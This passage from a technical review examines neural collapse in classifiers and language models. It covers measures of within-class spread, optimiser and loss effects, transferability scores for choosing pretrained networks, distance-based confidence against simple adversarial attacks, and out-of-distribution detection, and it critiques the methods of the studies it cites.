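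Wu and Papyan also report that the spread within classes fell dramatically with scale, but their measure can't support that conclusion by itself. It takes the usual ratio of within-class to between-class variance and divides it by the squared distance between the class means. Doubling every embedding therefore leaves the usual ratio unchanged but divides their measure by four, and their class means did grow longer with width and training.

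Abrahao (2026) found in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that a measure with this extra factor created a false scaling trend in an earlier version of the study. Abrahao instead calculated the share of total variance within token classes, a quantity that doesn't depend on the scale of the embeddings. The 14 models came from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

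In 13 of the 14 models, 79% to 91% of the variance lay within token classes. The share was 69% in GPT-2 XL, which Abrahao treats as a degenerate case because its class means nearly lie on a line. In the other 13 models, a typical embedding was 1.9 to 3.3 times as far from its token's mean as that mean was from the overall mean. The within-class share was 83% in the smallest Pythia model and 89% in the largest, but no family showed a consistent trend with size.

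Abrahao argues that this spread stores information about the context and is not unfinished collapse. The log ratio of two tokens' probabilities is linear in the embedding, so if the ratio varies between contexts that have the same next token, the embeddings of those contexts must differ along w_a − w_b. For categories of two tokens, Abrahao proves a lower bound on the spread that grows with how much information the context carries about which token comes next. Collapsing such embeddings onto their means would worsen the predictions.

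With this much spread, the embeddings do not sit on their class means, so agreement between the head and the nearest-class-mean rule depends on where the boundaries lie, which variance shares do not reveal. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a different target geometry, in which the singular vectors of a matrix built from the training data determine the embeddings and weight vectors, up to rotation and scaling.

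### Optimisers and weight decay

Balanced classes and enough dimensions do not guarantee alignment either. Zhao and colleagues found weak alignment under AdamW and attribute it to how AdamW applies weight decay. Under ordinary gradient descent, the cross-entropy gradients of the weight vectors sum to zero across classes, so weight decay shrinks the sum of the weight vectors towards zero. Adaptive optimisers rescale each entry of the gradient separately, so their updates no longer cancel.

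Sign gradient descent is the extreme case because it keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Gradient entries of −2, 1 and 1 for three classes sum to zero, but their signs sum to 1, so a step can push the sum of the weights away from zero. If weight decay is part of the gradient, as in Adam, it dominates once the loss gradients become small, and the sum returns towards zero. If the optimiser applies weight decay separately, as AdamW does, the steps keep their full size however small the gradients become. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in this second case, the sum settles at a positive value for sign gradient descent on free embeddings.

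Alignment here is measured as the distance between the weights and the centred class means after normalising both. Two unrelated matrices give about √2, or 1.41. For a ResNet9 on FashionMNIST, the distance was 0.35 with stochastic gradient descent, 0.29 with Adam and 0.78 with AdamW. Sign gradient descent with momentum and decoupled weight decay gave 1.40, no better than chance.

These differences can't be seen from the training loss. Two runs that differed only in momentum (0.7 and 0.9) reached almost the same loss but considerably different collapse measures. The effect on decisions is harder to see, because these networks classified nearly all their training images correctly, leaving few on which the classifier and the nearest class mean could disagree.

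### Fixing the lengths

Koromilas and colleagues argue that standard training does not reach neural collapse because cross-entropy leaves the lengths of embeddings and weights unconstrained. Halving the weight vectors and doubling the embeddings leaves every logit unchanged but lowers a penalty on the classifier head. Weight decay on the earlier layers limits this rescaling only indirectly. Penalising weights, embeddings and biases together would fix the lengths, but it requires tuning three penalties.

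Normalised losses remove the problem by giving every embedding u and weight vector ŵ_c unit length, dropping the biases and dividing the logits by a temperature τ. The offsets are then equal, so the classifier always chooses the nearest weight vector, even before training. Whether it also follows the nearest-class-mean rule depends on how closely the weight vectors match the class means.

The existing loss of this kind, NormFace, is cross-entropy on the normalised logits. Koromilas and colleagues propose two alternatives that compare each class's weight vector with the embeddings in a batch of M examples, instead of comparing each embedding with C weight vectors. Their first loss, NTCE, is

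−log [exp(ŵ_y·u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(ŵ_y·u_j/τ)]

where j runs over the whole batch. The sum includes other examples of class y, so minimising it pushes those embeddings away from their own weight vector. The second loss, NONL, removes them from the sum.

Koromilas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR and ResNet50 networks on ImageNet. The last two columns measure collapse on the CIFAR-100 training set. The effective rank is the number of directions in which the class means spread out evenly, with a maximum of 99. The alignment error is the average squared distance between an embedding and its class's weight vector.

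| Loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy | Effective rank of class means | Alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.1% | 75.4% | 57.1 | 0.83 |
| NormFace | 72.4% | 76.4% | 96.2 | 0.01 |
| NTCE | 72.9% | 76.7% | 99.0 | 0.01 |
| NONL | 73.6% | 76.5% | 99.0 | 0.01 |

The geometry changed far more than the accuracy. Part of the gap in alignment may come from the measure, which uses uncentred embeddings. A network whose embeddings have a nonzero overall mean would have a positive error even under exact collapse. The accuracy gains can't be attributed to collapse alone, since the new losses change the lengths, the temperature and the set of comparisons at the same time. NTCE and NONL need large batches to work well, which Koromilas and colleagues acknowledge is a practical drawback.

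Normalising alone did not solve the problem of unequal class sizes. On CIFAR-100 with a 100:1 class imbalance, NormFace scored 35.9%, cross-entropy 37.4% and NONL 40.0%.

The temperature still matters once the lengths are fixed. In *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) multiplied the normalised logits by a factor γ, which corresponds to 1/τ. With γ = 64, every model reached 100% training accuracy, but the classes were neither compact nor well separated. With γ = 0.1, the geometry was better but the classification was very poor. Moderate values gave the best results on both.

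The force on an embedding explains the failure at γ = 64. If an embedding has a margin of 0.2 before scaling, each competing class at that margin contributes exp(−12.8), or about 0.000003, and the embedding almost stops moving. At γ = 10, the contribution is 0.14. Jiang and colleagues, however, needed a small temperature, and therefore a large factor, to reach the softmax code. Both findings can hold because a large factor can improve the arrangement that minimises the loss while slowing the approach to it.

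### Collapse on new data

As the ImageNet networks showed, test embeddings do not generally collapse onto their own class means. Each could instead lie on the mean of the class the network predicts, in which case the head and the rule would agree on every test example, however many they misclassified. Agreement on new data is therefore not evidence of accuracy.

Yang and colleagues measured the cosines between centred class means on test images, using CIFAR-100 with a 50:1 imbalance. The average cosine was slightly below zero with both the trained and the fixed head, but this is not very informative because centring largely fixes the average. The standard deviation is more informative, and it was much smaller with the fixed head. Neither statistic measures how far individual test embeddings lie from their class means.

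Researchers disagree about whether collapse improves generalisation or merely accompanies it. To remove the effect of model size, Wu and Papyan trained the same two-layer language model 21 times with different random seeds and compared each collapse measure with the validation loss.

| Measure | Share of variation explained (R²) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with nearest class mean | 0.49 | 0.0001 |
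| Even spread of class means over a sphere | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment of weights and means | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Equal angles between class means | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Spread within classes | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Equal lengths of class means | 0.03 | 0.49 |

Wu and Papyan suggest that collapse may be a factor in generalisation in its own right. The evidence is limited because they trained each of these models for only one epoch, and a correlation across seeds does not show which quantity affects the other. The strongest result also partly follows from how they measured agreement. They used the validation text, where the head and the nearest-class-mean rule agree whenever both predict the right token. The spread within classes, which is what most people mean by collapse, had one of the weakest links to the loss.

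Transfer results are also mixed. Koromilas and colleagues froze their trained networks and fitted new heads on eight other datasets. The average score was 67.0% for cross-entropy, 70.7% for NONL and 54.6% for the fixed ETF head. In their CIFAR measurements, both alternatives spread the class means more evenly than cross-entropy, so more even class means did not reliably improve transfer.

Collapse should arguably also harm transfer to finer categories. If a network collapsed all its images of dogs onto one point, no new head could tell the breeds apart. Koromilas and colleagues list this concern among the limitations of their work. Their results on fine-grained data are mixed. On a dataset of car models, accuracy was 25.9% for cross-entropy, 38.1% for NONL and 9.8% for the fixed head.

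## Uses of the distance view and their results

People with a new classification task often have more pretrained networks to choose from than they have time to fine-tune. They can use distances between embeddings to predict, with little computation, which network will do best. Researchers have also used distances to measure a network's confidence in its answer and to detect inputs unlike its training data.

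### Choosing a pretrained model

A transferability score is a single number computed, without any training, from a pretrained network's embeddings of a new task's labelled images. To test such a score, researchers rank several networks by it and compare that ranking with the one by accuracy after fine-tuning. Kendall's τ measures the agreement as the share of pairs of networks that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The weighted version used below gives more weight to pairs that include one of the best networks.

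In *Occam's model*, Singh and colleagues proposed the pairwise normalised interclass distance, or INT. It is the average distance between embeddings of different classes:

INT = 2/(C(C − 1)) · Σ_{a<b} 1/(N_a N_b) · Σ_{i in a, j in b} ‖z_i − z_j‖

A higher INT score predicts better accuracy. INT is based on a simplified loss that drops an embedding's distance to its own centre and keeps its distances to the other centres. Because a new task has no trained head, it has no implicit centres, and INT uses the embeddings of the other classes instead.

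A rival score measures how close the embeddings of the new data already are to neural collapse. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Pre-trained Models Are from Neural Collapse on the Target Dataset*, call it the neural collapse transferability index, or NCTI. It adds three terms:

- how little the predictions vary within each class
- how easily the embeddings could form the collapsed geometry, estimated by the sum of the singular values of the embedding matrix
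- the average probability that a nearest-mean classifier, using Mahalanobis distance, gives to the correct class

Wang and colleagues rescale each term to run from 0 to 1 across the candidate networks, so a network's score depends on the other candidates.

Singh and colleagues compared INT with NCTI and several other published scores. The table gives the average weighted τ in five tests.

| Test | Networks | Datasets | INT | NCTI | Best other published score |
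|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image models | 6 or 7 | 7 | 0.70 | −0.28 | 0.38 (TransRate) |
| The same, 40 images per class | 6 or 7 | 7 | 0.57 | −0.27 | 0.24 (ETran) |
| Larger image models | 6 | 7 | 0.23 | −0.19 | 0.14 (SFDA) |
| Models pretrained without labels | 10 | 3 | 0.752 | not tested | 0.749 (SFDA) |
| Models fine-tuned on other datasets | 24 | 3 | 0.464 | not tested | 0.464 (TransRate) |

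INT clearly leads only in the first two rows. With larger models its average is low, and on photographs of cars its τ was −0.49. Singh and colleagues attribute the worst results there mainly to two networks that reached only 10% to 35% accuracy.

The model pools are small. The paper's text names six small models, though its appendix lists seven. Six networks form only 15 pairs, and the ordinary τ between two unrelated rankings of six items has a standard deviation of about 0.35. Averaging over seven datasets reduces this noise only if the datasets are independent tests, and they don't appear to be. INT has a τ of 0.77 on both the flower and the sports images, NCTI has −0.37 on both, and several other scores also have matching values, as one would expect if the networks ranked in the same order on both. Even if the seven datasets amounted to a single test, 0.70 would be two standard deviations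 above zero, so it is unlikely to be chance. The 0.23 for larger models could easily be chance.

### What INT rewards

For squared distances, the average between two classes splits into three parts. Write z_i − z_j as (m_a − m_b) + (z_i − m_a) − (z_j − m_b), square it and average over all pairs. The cross terms vanish because deviations from a mean average to zero, which leaves

average of ‖z_i − z_j‖² = ‖m_a − m_b‖² + Var_a + Var_b

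Var_a and Var_b are the within-class variances from Galanti and colleagues' measure of collapse. That measure divides the variance by the separation between class means, but this average adds them, so a large value can come from well-separated means or from widely scattered classes.

The six training embeddings from the nearest-mean example show the effect. In the table, the two class means stay at (1, 1) and (5, 3), and each embedding's deviation from its class mean is multiplied by a factor.

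| Factor | Average distance (INT) | Average squared distance | Nearest-class-mean errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (collapsed) | 4.47 | 20.0 | 0 of 6 |
| 1 (original) | 4.86 | 25.3 | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | 5.95 | 41.3 | 1 of 6 |

Doubling the scatter moves one class B embedding to (3, 1), on the wrong side of the boundary, but the score still rises. For fixed class means, INT is lowest when the classes have fully collapsed. INT uses unsquared distances, but the squared version ranked the networks almost as well (0.69 against 0.70), so the same analysis applies.

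INT also grows with the scale of the embeddings, although the head can offset a change of scale without changing any prediction. When Singh and colleagues tried cosine distance, which ignores the length of the embeddings, the average τ fell from 0.70 to −0.16. Much of INT's success may therefore come from length, but cosine distance also depends on where the origin lies, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length.

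If a network's architecture largely determines the length of its embeddings, INT would rank the networks almost identically for every task. That ranking could still produce a high τ if the same networks tend to perform best on every dataset. Comparing INT with average embedding length alone, or with one fixed ranking, would show how much the distances between classes contribute.

Scatter might help transfer. Wang and colleagues computed the terms of NCTI on a sample of the pretraining data and found that networks with more spread within the pretraining classes tended to transfer better. This fits the concern that collapse harms transfer to finer categories. The relationship seems to reverse on the new task's data. *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) found that ImageNet models whose embeddings of the new data were more collapsed transferred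 better. INT rewards spread on the new data, so neither finding directly explains its results.

### Benchmarks and independent tests

NCTI did much better in its own paper than in the table above. Wang and colleagues tested it on 11 ImageNet networks and 11 datasets, and it averaged 0.726, compared with 0.663 for SFDA. The choice of networks probably explains why the paper's results differ from the table's.

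Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, examined that pool of 11 networks, which many papers on transferability share. It consists largely of ResNets and DenseNets of different sizes, and the largest usually perform best. A fixed ranking, based mostly on size and made without looking at the data, had an average τ of 0.91 over six datasets. LogME, the best of the six published scores they tested, averaged 0.57. They did not test NCTI, but the results Wang and colleagues report for it on the same six datasets average 0.77, also below the fixed ranking.

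Singh and colleagues then removed the largest ResNets and DenseNets, leaving one network per family. All the scores they tested fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets. For the INT experiments, they had already avoided picking several sizes from one family, which makes that test harder, but the networks still ranged from 2.3 to 30.9 million parameters.

Two other groups have tested NCTI. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 scores in over 42,000 experiments that varied the pretraining data, the new task and the architecture. None did consistently well, and a simple check did better overall. Its score is the accuracy from classifying a held-out fifth of the new task's training images by their 200 nearest neighbours among the rest. The check uses cosine similarity, so rescaling a network's embeddings doesn't affect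 it. It also directly measures whether classes overlap, which INT can't do.

Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, tested seven scores, including NCTI, on eight medical image datasets. The candidates were all ResNet-18 models pretrained on different datasets, so differences in model size could not help the scores. All seven agreed poorly with the fine-tuning results.

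The rankings also depended on the sample. On five random samples of 5% of the breast ultrasound training data (about 27 images each), LogME ranked the network pretrained on blood cells last once and first four times. In fine-tuning, the same network ranked 3rd, 6th or 10th depending on the data used. No score can agree with a reference ranking that changes this much, so differences of a few hundredths in τ, such as those between INT and its rivals in the last two rows of the table, mean little.

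Neither group included INT, so the case for it rests on the experiments of the researchers who proposed it.

### Confidence from distance

Softmax confidence can be almost exactly 1 for an embedding far from every centre, such as (15, 5) in the worked example. Hess and colleagues proposed using the distance itself:

κ_c = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²)

This "Gauss-confidence" is 1 at the class mean and falls towards 0 with distance. If the centres in the example were class means, the confidence at (15, 5) would be about 10⁻¹⁰¹. An input's confidences don't have to sum to 1, so they can be low for every class. Hess and colleagues treat an input as an outlier if its highest confidence is below 1/C. With ten classes the threshold is 0.1, or a distance of about 1.5 from the nearest class mean.

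Cross-entropy alone does not require a network's embeddings to be that close to their class means. Hess and colleagues therefore add a refinement step after ordinary training. They compute the class means, then train the layers before the head to reduce the squared distance between each embedding and its class mean, as in centre loss. They call the result a Gauss network.

They tested it with one-pixel attacks, which try to change a network's answer by altering a single pixel. They used 500 CIFAR-10 images and three training runs per architecture.

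| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Gauss | Images misled, ordinary | Images misled, Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 92.5–93.0% | 92.7–93.1% | 44–52% | 13–18% |
| ResNet18 | 94.4–95.0% | 94.2–94.8% | 33–34% | 5–7% |

The attacks succeeded much less often, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the comparison changes two things at once. The refinement tightens the classes, and the outlier rule lets the Gauss network reject an input. Softmax can't reject inputs at the same threshold, because the largest of ten probabilities is never below 0.1. Hess and colleagues reply that most successful attacks on the ordinary networks had a softmax confidence above 0.5, so a low threshold wouldn't have caught them. That is a fair point about softmax, but it doesn't show how much of the Gauss network's advantage comes from rejection and how much from the tighter classes.

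The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. In a test on MNIST, the Gauss network lost accuracy more slowly as these changes grew.

Both attacks are weak, since one alters a single pixel and the other takes a single step. A stronger attack would take many small steps and aim them at the distance score. The exponential is also nearly flat far from a class mean, so a gradient-based attack can fail even when a small harmful change exists. The 2020 results are therefore good evidence of robustness to these two attacks, but they don't establish that distance-based confidence makes a network robust in general.

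### Spotting unfamiliar inputs

Hess and colleagues also report that ordinary networks generally assign an image of pure noise to some class with a confidence above 0.9, while the Gauss network's confidence is close to zero. Detecting inputs that belong to none of the training classes is a research field called out-of-distribution detection. Most recent detectors compute a score from the trained network's embeddings without changing the network.

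The standard distance-based detector fits a Gaussian to the training embeddings of each class, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes, as in linear discriminant analysis. It scores a new input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean and flags the input as unfamiliar if that distance is large. A later version, Mahalanobis++, first divides every embedding by its length.

*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) adds the variance, across classes, of an embedding's squared distances to the class means. The motivation comes from neural collapse. If the class means are all a distance K apart, an embedding exactly on its own mean has a squared distance of 0 to that mean and K² to the other C − 1, so the variance is K⁴(C − 1)/C². An embedding equally far from all the means has a variance of zero. A familiar input should therefore have a higher variance than an unfamiliar one.

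They compared the detectors on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark. The ImageNet figures are averages over three networks (ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B) and five sets of unfamiliar images, and the CIFAR-100 figures are for a ResNet-18 and six sets. AUROC is the probability that a familiar image gets a better score than an unfamiliar one, so 50% is chance. The middle column gives the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

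| Score | ImageNet AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted, ImageNet | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 80.75% | 66.41% | 78.71% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.24% | 62.86% | 66.85% |
| Mahalanobis distance, normalised length | 87.75% | 47.42% | 82.75% |
| The same with the variance term (MahaVar) | 88.64% | 44.74% | 83.80% |

Plain distance to the nearest class mean is no better than softmax confidence on ImageNet and much worse on CIFAR-100. A possible reason is that cross-entropy pushes embeddings outward, so a familiar image that the network classifies easily can have a very long embedding and lie far from its class mean. Dividing each embedding by its length removes this effect.

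The variance term solves much of the same problem in a different way. The term quadratic in z is the same in every class's squared distance, so it cancels from the variance across classes, as it does from the softmax. Kim and Yoon found that adding the variance to the plain distance, without normalising, raised the ImageNet AUROC from 80.24% to 86.76%, while the variance alone gave only 59.91%. The nearest distance and the differences between distances therefore carry different information, and softmax confidence uses only the differences.

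Kim and Yoon's theoretical argument for the variance term is less secure than their measurements. It assumes that every familiar embedding lies within K/2 of its own class mean, which would mean the nearest-class-mean rule never makes a mistake. ImageNet networks fall far short of that. The argument also needs at least C − 1 embedding dimensions, but ViT-B has only 768 for 1,000 classes. The variance term added only 0.30 points on ViT-B, against about 1.2 points on each of the other two networks.

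Distance-based scores do not work best on every network. On ResNet-50, methods that rescale the activations before computing a score from the logits did better than MahaVar. But one of these methods, SCALE, fell to 63.57% on Swin-B and 68.64% on ViT-B. On CIFAR-10, the distance to the nearest individual training embeddings gave 91.81%, compared with 91.12% for MahaVar.

Other detectors compare an embedding with the head's weight vectors instead of the class means. Under exact neural collapse the two would be equivalent, up to scale and centring. Liu and Qin (2025), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, subtract the global mean from the embedding and compare it with the weight vector of the predicted class in three ways. Averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images on ImageNet, the AUROC was

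- 75.2% for the Euclidean distance, after rescaling the weight vector to the length of the centred class mean
- 83.3% for the cosine of the angle between the two
- 84.4% for a projection, which combines the angle with the length of the weight vector

The projection performed best on all five sets. Liu and Qin suggest that the distance does worse because the rescaling factor is unreliable when collapse is incomplete. Embedding length may also matter, since it affects the distance but not the cosine.

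In Kim and Yoon's comparison, the full version of Liu and Qin's detector scored 85.17%, while plain Euclidean distance to the class means after normalising length scored 87.39%. The detectors differ in more than their reference points, but the result fits the evidence that weights and class means align only partially in networks of this size.
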